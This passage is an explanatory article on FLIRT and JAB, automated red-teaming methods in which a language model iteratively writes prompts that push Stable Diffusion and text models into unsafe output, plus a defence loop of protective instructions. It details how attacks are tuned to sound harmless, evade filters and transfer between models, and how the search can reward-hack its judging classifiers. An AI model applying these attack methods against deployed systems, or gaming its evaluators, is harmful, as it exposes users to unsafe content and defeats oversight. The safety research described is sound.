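# FLIRT and JAB: Aram Galstyan's co-authored work on automated red teaming with feedback loops

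## What automated red teaming is and how FLIRT's feedback loop works

FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) and JAB (Joint Adversarial Prompting and Belief Augmentation) are two methods for finding inputs that make a generative AI model produce unsafe output. In both, a language model writes test inputs for another model, and automatic classifiers score the outputs. Those scores determine which earlier inputs serve as examples when the first model writes the next one. FLIRT works against text-to-image models and models that generate text. JAB combines the same attack with a second loop that writes protective instructions for the model under attack.

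A group at Amazon published both *FLIRT* and *JAB* (both Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). *FLIRT* appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and was presented in Miami in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. *JAB* followed on 16 November 2023, with a poster at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Each paper has nine authors, seven of whom worked on both, with Ninareh Mehrabi listed first and Aram Galstyan eighth. Galstyan's affiliation is Amazon Alexa AI on *JAB* and Amazon AGI Foundations on the conference version of *FLIRT*. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute also lists him as a research director and the former head of its AI division. Mehrabi did her doctorate there with Galstyan and Fred Morstatter before joining Amazon, according to her biography on Underline, a site for conference talks. *FLIRT* has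 no statement of individual contributions, so no particular idea in it can be traced to Galstyan alone.

### Red teaming by hand and by machine

Red teaming means testing a model by searching for inputs that make it behave unsafely, so that developers find the failures before the public does. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this kind.

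The obvious way to red team a model is to pay people to write hostile inputs, but this is expensive. Each input takes time and ingenuity, so the tests stay few and tend to resemble one another. Perez and colleagues used a language model to write half a million questions, and compared them with a collection of human attacks that had 2,598 questions suitable for opening a conversation. Testing can also harm the testers, who have to look at the outputs they provoke, and FLIRT gives this as a reason for preferring automatic evaluation.

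Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, established the basic setup that later work followed. A red model writes test prompts, the target model (the model being tested) answers them, and a classifier estimates the probability that each answer is harmful. In their main experiment, the target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on the language model Gopher, and Gopher also served as the red model. They began without example questions, giving the red model only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and having it fill in the first item repeatedly. Of the 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

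Their next method, stochastic few-shot generation (SFS), reuses those questions through in-context learning, a language model's ability to continue a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The red model again receives the opening of the list, but now the list starts with five of the earlier questions, and the model writes the next. SFS picks the five at random, with each question's chance proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply to it was offensive and T is a "temperature", which Perez and colleagues set to 1/10. At that setting, a question with r = 0.9 has e^8 (roughly 3,000) times the chance of one with r = 0.1. The selection therefore strongly favours questions that have already worked, but the examples still vary. SFS drew offensive replies more often than the first round had, with about the same diversity.

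Perez and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the red model's weights to reward success. This raised the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". Any search that rewards success is liable to repeat one successful approach in this way, and the same problem arises in FLIRT.

SFS has a different weakness because it draws all its examples from a pool that is complete before sampling starts. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that if nothing in the pool works, no choice of temperature will produce good examples. New successes also can't become examples for later prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues use SFS as the baseline for FLIRT, but their version starts from 1,000 prompts instead of the 500,000 that Perez and colleagues used. At the success rate Perez and colleagues saw with their chatbot, a pool of 1,000 would contain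 about 37 successes. The smaller pool is defensible because FLIRT also gets only 1,000 attempts, but it gives SFS much less to draw on than the original version had.

A separate line of work searched for individual words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text followed it. Their search starts from a dummy string, such as "the" repeated several times, and swaps tokens one at a time for others that make the chosen output more likely. It chooses which swaps to try using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would alter the model's error. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. The resulting strings are usually gibberish, so a filter that looks for improbable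 text can catch them.

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami, Morstatter and Galstyan (2022) tried to make the triggers fluent instead of gibberish. One variant adds a term to the search that rewards fluent strings. Their preferred variant uses the token search only to find single trigger words, then gives each word and the conversation so far to a dialogue model, which writes an utterance around the word. Toxicity classifiers score the candidates and the attacker picks one. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was around ten million for the original triggers and around 160 for the new utterances, compared with 39 for conversations with no attack in them.

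They tried three ways of picking the utterance. Picking the most toxic candidate provoked the target most often, and picking the least toxic provoked it least often. So the most effective attacks were also the easiest for an input filter to detect. A year later, the FLIRT paper said this token search required a lot of computation, a judgement that carries some weight because Mehrabi and Galstyan had worked on both.

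### The loop

FLIRT keeps the red model, the target and the classifier but drops the large pool and the gradients. It treats the target as a black box, needing only to send it inputs and read its outputs.

A run begins with a handful of seed prompts written by people. In the image experiments, the red model's context contains an instruction describing the task and four exemplars, which are short descriptions of scenes likely to yield an unsafe picture. Mehrabi and colleagues wrote three such sets to cover seven categories of content: sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment, hate, illegal activity and shocking material. Each exemplar starts with the same short label so that the red model can tell the examples from the instruction.

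The red model uses this context to write another, similar prompt. The target model generates an image from the prompt, and the classifiers score the image. If they label it safe, the list of exemplars normally stays the same and the red model writes another prompt, which differs from the last because the model samples its words at random. If they label the image unsafe, the new prompt becomes a candidate for the list. The loop runs for 1,000 iterations and learns only by updating the four-line list of exemplars, without changing any model's weights.

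This means FLIRT needs few resources, but it also relies heavily on the classifiers, which supply the loop's only feedback. For images, it uses NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which is broader. Q16 comes from Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. The name refers to a questionnaire for people who publish datasets, whose sixteenth question is whether the data, if viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". FLIRT uses that wording to define an unsafe image.

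Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 on CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with their captions. They used 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good, treating those with low average ratings as examples of inappropriate content and those with high averages as counterexamples. The method learned prompts that make CLIP separate the two groups. In cross-validation, the best version correctly classified 96.3% of the rated pictures held out from training.

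Schramowski and colleagues note that what counts as offensive depends on social norms, so Q16 partly reflects the people who did the rating. They also designed it to flag generously, as a first step before a person checks the flagged images. FLIRT omits this human check and counts an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet classifies it as unsafe, with a probability threshold of 0.5. Some of its successes may therefore be images that a human checker would have let through.

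For text, FLIRT uses a classifier from *ToxiGen* (2022), by Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues. They had a language model write more than 274,000 sentences that mention 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. Much of the toxic text is implicit, so a list of banned words would miss it. They showed that further training on these sentences improved existing hate speech detectors.

Another classifier, the Google-hosted Perspective API, scores text for toxicity, defined as language so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion. FLIRT uses it to measure how toxic the red model's prompts are, while JAB uses it to score the target's replies.

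### Updating the exemplars

Mehrabi and colleagues tried four rules for how a successful prompt affects the list of exemplars. Suppose the exemplars are A, B, C and D, and the red model then generates two successful prompts, first E and later F.

Under first in, first out (FIFO), the list is a queue. E joins at the back and A drops off the front, which leaves B, C, D, E. After F, the list is C, D, E, F. After two more successes, no human-written prompts remain. The red model then has only its own prompts to imitate, and Mehrabi and colleagues worried that it would drift away from what the seeds were meant to test.

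Last in, first out (LIFO) treats the list as a stack and changes only the top. E replaces D, giving A, B, C, E, and F then replaces E, giving A, B, C, F. Three of the four seeds stay for the whole run, so new prompts stay close to them. However, the list never contains more than one machine-written prompt, and F replaces E even if E was much better.

Neither rule asks how good the new prompt is, beyond the fact that it worked. The scoring rule does. It gives a number to a whole list X of exemplars:

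Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + … + λₙOₙ(X)

Each O is an objective, a property the attacker wants the list to have, and each λ is a weight that sets how much that property matters. When E succeeds, FLIRT compares the old list with every list made by replacing one item with E. With four exemplars, that makes five candidates: ABCD, EBCD, AECD, ABED and ABCE. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the list for the next iteration. E takes the same position as the prompt it replaces because the order of examples affects what a language model writes next.

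Mehrabi and colleagues define three objectives:

- *Attack effectiveness* adds up, over all the exemplars, the probabilities that Q16 and NudeNet assign to the resulting images. One exemplar can contribute anything from 0 to 2.
- *Diversity* adds up, over all pairs of exemplars, one minus their similarity. To get the similarity, FLIRT converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
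- *Low toxicity* adds up one minus each exemplar's toxicity according to Perspective API. It favours prompts that sound harmless and could slip past a filter on the input.

For text, the ToxiGen classifier's score replaces the two image scores. The paper defines this as the score of the prompt, but Mehrabi and colleagues presumably meant the response, since the experiment counts toxic responses and the image version scores the output.

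If effectiveness is the only objective, the algorithm doesn't need to compare five lists. A list's score is the sum of its items' scores, so the best swap always replaces the weakest item. Suppose four exemplars have the (invented) scores 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6, and a new prompt scores 1.0. Replacing the 0.6 raises the total from 4.0 to 4.4. Replacing the 0.9 would raise it only to 4.1, and replacing either of the others would lower it. The lowest score in the list is now 0.9, so a later successful prompt that scores 0.8 is left out, though FIFO or LIFO would have added it. Mehrabi and colleagues call this the greedy version of the algorithm. It has to store one score per exemplar, and the score a new prompt must beat never falls.

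Low toxicity also works as an objective in the greedy version, because it too is a property of single prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues gave effectiveness a weight of 1 and low toxicity a weight of 0.5. With those weights, a prompt with effectiveness 1.0 and toxicity 0.9 scores 1.05, while a milder-sounding prompt with effectiveness 0.8 and toxicity 0.1 scores 1.25. The two objectives seem likely to conflict, because the least toxic utterances did worst in the 2022 experiments, though those tested chatbots rather than image generators.

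Diversity is measured between pairs of prompts, so how much a prompt adds depends on the others in the list. Suppose any two of the four exemplars above have a similarity of 0.2. Each of the six pairs then contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so diversity is 4.8, and with equal weights the list scores 4.0 + 4.8 = 8.8. Now suppose the new prompt, which scores 1.0 for effectiveness, closely paraphrases the exemplar at 1.4, with a similarity of 0.95, and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. If it replaces the exemplar at 0.6, effectiveness rises to 4.4 as before, but one pair now contributes only 0.05, so diversity falls to 4.05 and the total to 8.45. If it replaces the exemplar it paraphrases, diversity stays at 4.8 but effectiveness falls to 3.6, for a total of 8.4. The other two swaps score even lower. FLIRT therefore keeps the original list, although the greedy version would have added the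 new prompt. Finding the best list requires scoring all five in full, as the general version of the algorithm does.

The diversity objective measures how far apart in meaning the few current exemplars are. The diversity reported in FLIRT's results tables is a different measure, the percentage of all generated prompts that are not repeats. Raising the objective is an indirect way of influencing that percentage.

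Under the last rule, scoring-LIFO, only the top of the stack can change, as in LIFO, so A, B and C stay. But E replaces D only if A, B, C, E scores higher than A, B, C, D. This keeps a weaker prompt from replacing a strong one, but a very strong prompt at the top could keep out every new prompt and leave the red model working from the same four examples for the rest of the run. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore added a forced update, which puts the newest prompt at the top regardless of its score when the stack has gone four iterations without a change in the image experiments, or five in the text experiments.

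## What FLIRT found in image and language models

Mehrabi and colleagues tested FLIRT mainly on Stable Diffusion v1-4, a 2022 image generator whose weights anyone could download. The red model was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Both kinds of model have changed a lot since, so the success rates below, which date from 2022 and 2023, are not estimates for current systems.

Each update rule ran for 1,000 iterations from each of the three seed sets, and the main results are averages of the three runs. Set 1 states explicitly what should be visible in each picture. Set 2 covers similar scenes in fewer words, and Set 3 contains new scenes to check that the results don't depend on the first two sets.

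For the SFS baseline, GPT-Neo wrote the starting pool from the instruction alone. SFS tested that pool on the target before writing its final 1,000 prompts, so it queried the target twice as often as FLIRT did. But SFS had none of FLIRT's human-written exemplars, so the comparison tests the effect of those exemplars as well as FLIRT's feedback loop.

### Safe Stable Diffusion

The other four targets were settings of Safe Stable Diffusion, which steers image generation away from unsafe content without retraining the model. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced the method. Ordinary Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps. At each step it predicts the noise once with the user's prompt and once without any prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt. The safe version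 adds a third prediction, based on a fixed list of unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and drug use, and pushes the picture away from it. Apart from a momentum term, the combined prediction is

ε₀ + s[(ε_p − ε₀) − μ(ε_u − ε₀)]

Here ε₀ is the prediction without text, ε_p is the prediction with the user's prompt, and ε_u is the prediction with the unwanted concepts. The number s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt, and μ sets the strength of the safety correction. The method computes μ separately for each part of the picture's internal representation, and μ is zero wherever ε_p exceeds ε_u by at least a chosen threshold.

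The weak setting has a threshold of 0 and starts correcting after 15 steps, so it mostly changes details. The max setting has a threshold of 1 and corrects from the first step, which can change the whole composition.

Schramowski and colleagues measured the effect by generating ten images for each of 4,703 prompts from a public gallery of AI images. Q16 or NudeNet flagged 39% of the images from plain Stable Diffusion, and 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the weak, medium, strong and max settings. Two of the researchers had also built Q16. They and their colleagues warn that it flags some unobjectionable images, with a false positive rate roughly equal to the 9% flagged at the max setting, so much of that 9% may be classifier error.

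### Success rates and repetition

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, FLIRT can adapt to the target. The table shows attack effectiveness, the percentage of prompts that produced an image flagged by Q16 or NudeNet, for three of FLIRT's four update rules and for SFS. The percentage of unique prompts is in brackets. Prompts were scored only on effectiveness here.

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | FIFO | SFS |
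|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 85.2 (57.1) | 69.7 (97.3) | 54.2 (40.3) | 33.6 (97.8) |
| Safe, weak | 79.4 (71.6) | 68.2 (97.1) | 61.6 (46.9) | 34.4 (97.3) |
| Safe, medium | 90.8 (30.8) | 56.3 (95.1) | 54.7 (66.8) | 23.9 (98.7) |
| Safe, strong | 84.6 (38.1) | 41.8 (91.9) | 67.3 (33.3) | 18.6 (99.1) |
| Safe, max | 41.0 (88.8) | 34.6 (96.8) | 46.7 (47.3) | 14.1 (98.0) |

Every FLIRT rule beat SFS on every target. This includes plain LIFO, though its result fell from 63.1% on Stable Diffusion to 33.3% at the max setting. The order among FLIRT's rules is less certain, because results varied widely from one seed set to another. FIFO beat scoring at the max setting, but the standard deviations, 21.4 points for FIFO and 11.9 for scoring, are too large to tell from three runs which is better. On plain Stable Diffusion, scoring beat SFS by more than 50 points, which is much larger than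 their standard deviations of 13.5 and 14.2.

The wording of the seeds explains some of the variation. On plain Stable Diffusion, scoring reached 93.2% with the detailed prompts of Set 1, 79.3% with less detailed exemplars and the same instruction, and 69.5% with Set 2, where the instruction was also shorter.

Scoring also did better against the medium safety setting than against the unprotected model, which is odd if attack effectiveness measures how safe the target is. The likely reason is repetition, since Mehrabi and colleagues observe that once the red model finds a strong prompt, it keeps producing that prompt or close variants. A run that finds such a prompt early will have a high success rate even if the target resists every other prompt.

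Developers get little from the same failure several hundred times over. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many different prompts succeeded, but their two percentages put limits on the number. On the medium setting, 1,000 scoring prompts contained 308 different ones, if "unique" means that each prompt counts once, and 92 attempts failed. At most, all 308 succeeded at least once. At least 216 did, because 92 failures can account for no more than 92 prompts that never worked. The same arithmetic gives these ranges for the number of different successful prompts per 1,000:

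| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 423–571 | 670–697 | 314–336 |
| Safe, weak | 510–716 | 653–682 | 317–344 |
| Safe, medium | 216–308 | 514–563 | 226–239 |
| Safe, strong | 227–381 | 337–418 | 177–186 |
| Safe, max | 298–410 | 314–346 | 121–141 |

Scoring looked almost four times as effective as SFS on the medium setting, but it may not have found more distinct failures there. Scoring-LIFO found about twice as many distinct failures as SFS on every target. It looks like the better rule for someone who wants a varied list of failures on plain Stable Diffusion and the medium setting, but the ranges overlap on the other three targets.

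These counts still overstate variety for all the methods, since two prompts that differ by one word count as different. Mehrabi and colleagues also measured how much wording each generated prompt shared with its closest seed. Many shared little, whereas 1,000 prompts made by mechanically editing the seeds stayed close to the seeds' wording. Giving the diversity objective more weight in scoring raised the share of unique prompts but reduced effectiveness.

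### Other models, filters and seeds

The remaining image experiments used only Set 1, where scoring did very well, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

With other red models, the amount of repetition depended on the model. BLOOM, with 3 billion parameters, succeeded 86.6% of the time against the weak safety setting, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, so at most 39 different prompts produced all 866 successes. Falcon, with 7 billion, succeeded 95.4% of the time on the same target, with 90.5% of its prompts unique. Its prompts were similarly varied on every target except the max setting, where it succeeded 77.1% of the time with 34.0% unique. SFS with Falcon never succeeded more than 21.9% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that scoring suffers from repetition with the new models as it did with GPT-Neo, but their figures for Falcon mostly show little repetition.

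They next switched on Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which compares each finished image with a list of unsafe concepts and withholds close matches. Scoring still succeeded 86.3% of the time on the plain model, compared with 93.2% without the filter. It reached 57.3% on the medium setting and 55.0% on strong. On the max setting, Scoring reached 23.4% and FIFO 77.7%, though only 17.5% of FIFO's prompts were unique. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the filter can stop sexual images but not violence or gore. FLIRT's seeds include prompts for both, which may help explain why the attacks kept working.

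A developer might instead filter out toxic prompts, so Mehrabi and colleagues tested that defence by adding the low-toxicity objective. On plain Stable Diffusion, the share of prompts that Perspective API rated toxic fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, and attack effectiveness fell from 93.2% to 53.6%. The two objectives therefore conflict there, as the 2022 chatbot experiments suggested they might, but more than half the attempts still worked. On the weak setting, toxic prompts fell from 43.6% to none, while effectiveness rose from 84.7% to 98.2%. The objective gives no reason to expect a rise, so chance differences between runs probably played a part.

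Even without the new objective, only 1.2% of the prompts used against the strong setting were toxic, and 86.8% succeeded, so a toxicity filter on the input would have stopped almost none of them. The gallery prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected were similar. Only 1.5% were toxic, but plain Stable Diffusion turned them into flagged images 39% of the time.

Successful prompts also worked on other targets. Of the prompts that the scoring strategy found against plain Stable Diffusion, 93.8% worked on the weak setting and 54.7% on the max setting. Prompts found against the strong setting worked at least 97.9% of the time on the three less protected targets, but only 55.6% of the time on the max setting. An attacker could therefore prepare prompts on one version and use them on another. The results don't show transfer to an unrelated image generator, because all five targets are versions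 of Stable Diffusion. If the test included repeated prompts, a few of them could largely determine the percentages.

Mehrabi and colleagues also replaced FLIRT's human-written seeds, which had given it a head start, with four prompts that produced no unsafe images, although some still hinted at violence and the instruction still asked for inappropriate content. Scoring and scoring-LIFO both exceeded 40% on plain Stable Diffusion. When two of the four seeds were unsafe, scoring exceeded 90%. FLIRT can therefore produce unsafe images without unsafe seeds, but its lead over SFS, which averaged 33.6% in the main experiment, is then much smaller.

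For text, GPT-Neo was both the red model and the target, with new seed questions meant to draw hateful answers. The ToxiGen classifier labelled 52.4% of the responses toxic under scoring-LIFO, 50.9% under scoring, 46.2% under LIFO and 38.8% under FIFO. The figure for SFS was only 9.9%, although Perez and colleagues had designed it for language models. The loop therefore works on text as well as images, but these results are little evidence about chatbots, because GPT-Neo is a plain text predictor that was not trained to refuse.

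### The same classifiers as guide and judge

In all these experiments, the same classifiers guide the search and measure its success. If Q16 and NudeNet repeatedly make the same mistake, FLIRT can learn to provoke it. Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the goal itself.

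To address the problem of classifier error, Mehrabi and colleagues flipped some of the classifiers' labels at random. Scoring stayed well ahead of SFS on plain Stable Diffusion, reaching 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped, while SFS reached 36.7%, 36.9% and 40.5%.

Those figures are close to what the flips would produce even if they had no effect on the search. If 93.2% of prompts succeed and a fifth of all labels are then flipped, the measured rate becomes 0.8 × 93.2 + 0.2 × 6.8, or 75.9%. The flips also explain the rise for SFS, since they create more false successes than false failures when most attempts fail. The test does show that FLIRT tolerates noisy feedback.

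Systematic classifier errors can inflate the measured success rate far more than random ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless images. If it does so at random, a prompt that gets one false success has only a 5% chance of getting another, and so do prompts modeled on it. Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly flags every harmless picture in one particular style, and that such pictures make up 5% of the total at first. Once a prompt for one of these pictures joins the exemplars, the red model writes more prompts like it, and the classifier flags the resulting images too. The measured success rate could approach 100% even if none of the images were unsafe.

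Q16 and NudeNet make errors that depend on the kind of picture. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers on about 10,000 images that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. Roughly half were AI-generated, mostly by Stable Diffusion. Flagging an image if either Q16 or NudeNet did, as FLIRT does, gave an F1 score of 0.665. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that get flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Q16 alone scored 0.784 on shocking images but 0.475 on harassment. The classifiers missed some unsafe images, such as nudity or violence in an artistic style, and misses would make FLIRT look less successful than it was.

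Qu and colleagues also added small disturbances to images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Random noise left accuracy on AI-generated images at 99.9% or above for both Q16 and NudeNet. Disturbances within the same size limit, but chosen by an algorithm to cause errors, cut accuracy to as low as 0.1% for Q16 and 0.3% for NudeNet. The algorithm could change individual pixels and use the classifiers' gradients, whereas FLIRT can only change the words of a prompt, so it is a far weaker search. But the experiment shows that resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to a search.

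Studies of text models provide more direct evidence. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes another automated red-teaming loop, including a version guided by the probability of "unsafe" that Llama Guard, a text safety classifier, assigns. That version did better than the standard one when Llama Guard judged the results, but worse when GPT-4 did. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language-model judges with 6,642 human labels and finds the judges close to chance on the outputs of several attacks. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variants and keeps whatever the judge flags had the highest apparent success rate, but the lowest after correction for false positives. Neither study tested image classifiers, so they show that the risk exists but not how much it affected FLIRT.

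As a precaution, later work on image models uses more than one automatic judge. *GenBreak* (2025) combines the scores of three detectors to make reward hacking harder. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) runs FLIRT on newer generators and reports results under several judges. But a second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. In the comparison with human labels, several language-model judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

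Human labels would supply the missing figure, the share of flagged images that people also consider unsafe. Multiplying attack effectiveness by that share gives a corrected success rate. If people confirmed 60% of scoring's flagged images on plain Stable Diffusion and 90% of SFS's (both figures invented), the corrected rates would be 51% and 30%. Even if people confirmed all of SFS's flagged images, scoring would lose its lead only if they rejected more than about 60% of its own. That seems unlikely on the plain model, because most of the successful prompts that Mehrabi and colleagues print describe nudity or gore outright. The results at the stronger safety settings are more doubtful, because the prompts sound milder and the generator suppresses much of the content they describe. At the max setting, SFS's 14.1% isn't far above the false positive rate that Schramowski and colleagues reported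 for Q16.

Such a check takes some organisation. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that yield unsafe images, Quaye and colleagues hired 14 professional raters, had five of them judge each submission and gave them access to support. A tenth of the items had known answers, and the raters got 92% of those images right. People also disagree about what is unsafe, and agreement among the *UnsafeBench* annotators was only moderate. But disagreements among human raters would at least be independent of FLIRT's search. A few hundred images sampled from each method after the runs would be enough for a useful estimate.

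Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that classifier noise may affect their results and cite the label-flipping test as reassurance. They add that people could replace the classifiers in the loop. Their wish to spare testers is a good reason not to have people rate thousands of images during the search, but a weaker reason not to have them check a sample afterwards.

In a brief statement on misuse, Galstyan and his co-authors write that malicious users could run FLIRT to produce unsafe content, but that the benefit of finding weaknesses outweighs this danger. They released the code and estimated neither the benefit nor the danger. For the models they tested, the added danger was probably small, since anyone with the weights could already generate unsafe images and turn the filter off. A method that finds mild-sounding prompts and transfers them between models would be more useful against a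 commercial service, where users can't remove the safeguards.

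## How JAB pairs the attack with a defence

FLIRT finds prompts that make a model fail but leaves the repair to the developer. Developers usually train the model further on its failures, which requires access to its weights. JAB instead protects the target model with a belief, a short plain-language instruction placed before every input, such as one to avoid hateful comments. A second language model, the belief generator, writes the beliefs, and JAB improves them with the kind of loop that FLIRT uses for attacks. The two loops run together, so JAB tests each new attack against the best belief so far and each new belief against the latest attack.

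### BELIEVE

JAB takes its defensive loop from an earlier method called BELIEVE, which the JAB paper cites as an anonymous preprint because it was still under review. Bauer, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) presented *BELIEVE* at a workshop that June. Five of its six authors, including Galstyan, also worked on JAB.

BELIEVE aims to reduce bias. The belief generator starts from four human-written beliefs and writes another. With the new belief added, the target model then answers a fixed set of evaluation prompts, two or four for each social group. The belief's score is the share of answers that a sentiment classifier rates as neutral. New beliefs join the list by the same rule as exemplars in the greedy version of FLIRT, and the loop runs 100 times.

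The results were mixed. Bauer and colleagues tested the beliefs on BOLD, a set of prompts about people of different professions, genders, races, religions and political views. With OPT-IML, a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the chosen beliefs reduced the share of negative text from 11.7% to 9.2% on prompts about gender and from 18.3% to 13.9% on prompts about politics, but increased it from 13.8% to 24.0% on prompts about race. A belief written by hand increased the share on race prompts almost as much, to 22.3%.

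High-scoring beliefs didn't always make sense. One that Bauer and colleagues selected for prompts about race was just an instruction to add any information that users might find helpful. They recommend that a person choose among the high-scoring beliefs, a step that JAB leaves out.

### One iteration of JAB

A belief that does well on a fixed set of prompts may fail on prompts nobody thought to include, so JAB tests beliefs on attacks from a FLIRT red model. In each iteration, the red model writes an attack from its list of four exemplars, and the belief generator writes a belief from its own list of four. The red model receives only earlier attacks and the belief generator receives only earlier beliefs, so they influence each other only through the scores.

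To score an attack, JAB runs the target twice, once with the best belief on the current list in front of the attack and once with the attack alone. If F is the toxicity that Perspective API assigns to a response, from 0 to 1, then

Score(attack) = F(response with best belief) + λ₁F(response without belief)

Mehrabi and colleagues set the weight λ₁ to 1. Counting the protected response rewards attacks that get past the current defence, and counting the unprotected response as well gives some credit to strong attacks that the belief blocks.

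A belief scores well if the responses it leads to are harmless. The "fully jabbed" version averages 1 − F over the four seed attacks and every attack generated so far. The "partially jabbed" version uses only the seeds and the newest attack:

Score(belief) = average of (1 − F) over the seeds + λ₂(1 − F) for the newest attack

Here too the weight is 1, so the newest attack counts as much as all four seeds together, and attacks from earlier iterations don't count. In the full version, the newest attack makes up only 1/104 of the score by the hundredth iteration.

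Suppose JAB is in its second iteration and the best belief on the list is P (all the toxicity values here are invented). The red model's new attack draws a response with toxicity 0.8 from the unprotected target and 0.7 from the target with P, so it scores 1.5. An attack that drew 0.9 without the belief but only 0.1 with it would score 1.0, despite provoking a worse response from the unprotected target. Meanwhile the belief generator has written a new belief, Q, and the target's responses to the attacks have these toxicities:

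| Belief | Each of the four seeds | Previous attack | Newest attack | Full score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Suppose belief P handles every older attack better than belief Q, but Q handles the newest one better. The full version keeps P as its best belief, while the partial version moves Q to the top, so the red model's next attack will face a different defence in each. The partial version adapts faster, but it can discard a belief that still works against older attacks.

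JAB also re-scores the beliefs already on the list in every iteration, because the attacks have changed since those beliefs were added. A belief's score can therefore fall, whereas in greedy FLIRT an exemplar's score is fixed. The published algorithm does not re-score attacks, so an attack that scored high against a weak early belief could stay on the list after a later belief has made it harmless.

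This re-scoring accounts for most of the computation. Mehrabi and colleagues give no figures, but the totals can be calculated from their settings. Each iteration has five beliefs to score, the four on the list and the new one. In the full version, iteration t has 4 + t attacks and so needs 5(4 + t) outputs from the target, or 27,250 over 100 iterations. The partial version needs 5 × 5 = 25 outputs per iteration, or 2,500 in total. Saving earlier results would reduce these totals to about 5,900 and 900, because each listed belief would only need to be tested against the newest attack. Scoring the new attacks adds only 200 outputs. After tuning, the winning belief adds only a few words to each input.

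### Results under live attack

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-Neo and with Falcon Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model with some training in following instructions. In each case, a single model served as red model, target and belief generator. After 100 iterations of tuning, they put the highest-scoring belief in front of every test input.

In one test, a new FLIRT red model attacked each target for 1,000 iterations, starting from seeds that the tuning hadn't used. Mehrabi and colleagues tailored those seeds to each target to make the attack effective. The other test used RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed collection of about 100,000 inputs. The table gives the percentage of responses that Perspective API rated toxic.

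| Test | Target | No belief | BELIEVE | Partially jabbed | Fully jabbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live attack | GPT-Neo | 46.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Live attack | Falcon Instruct | 15.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-Neo | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Falcon Instruct | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The paper's introduction describes these gains as reductions of up to 46% under live attack and up to 1.5% on RealToxicityPrompts, but both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the best belief removed more than 99% of GPT-Neo's toxic responses under live attack, and the best beliefs removed about 40% of each model's toxic responses on RealToxicityPrompts.

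BELIEVE alone achieved 97% of the improvement under live attack for GPT-Neo and 89% for Falcon Instruct. Tuning the belief against a live attacker reduced the remaining toxic responses from 15 per 1,000 to 1 for GPT-Neo, and from 31 to 16 for Falcon Instruct. Those counts are small, and Mehrabi and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. FLIRT also tends to repeat prompts that work, so a single prompt could account for several of the toxic responses. Still, the three methods ranked in the same order on both models, which is some evidence that the live attacker helped.

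The live test probably exaggerates how much a belief changes the response to any one prompt. A FLIRT red model learns only from its successes. It had many against the unprotected GPT-Neo but succeeded only about once in 1,000 attempts against the fully jabbed version, so it had to imitate its original seeds for most of that run. Depriving an attacker of feedback is a benefit, but it disappears if the attacker can practise on an unprotected copy of the model and reuse whatever works. Running the same saved set of attacks with and without the belief would have isolated the belief's effect.

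### Results on ordinary web text

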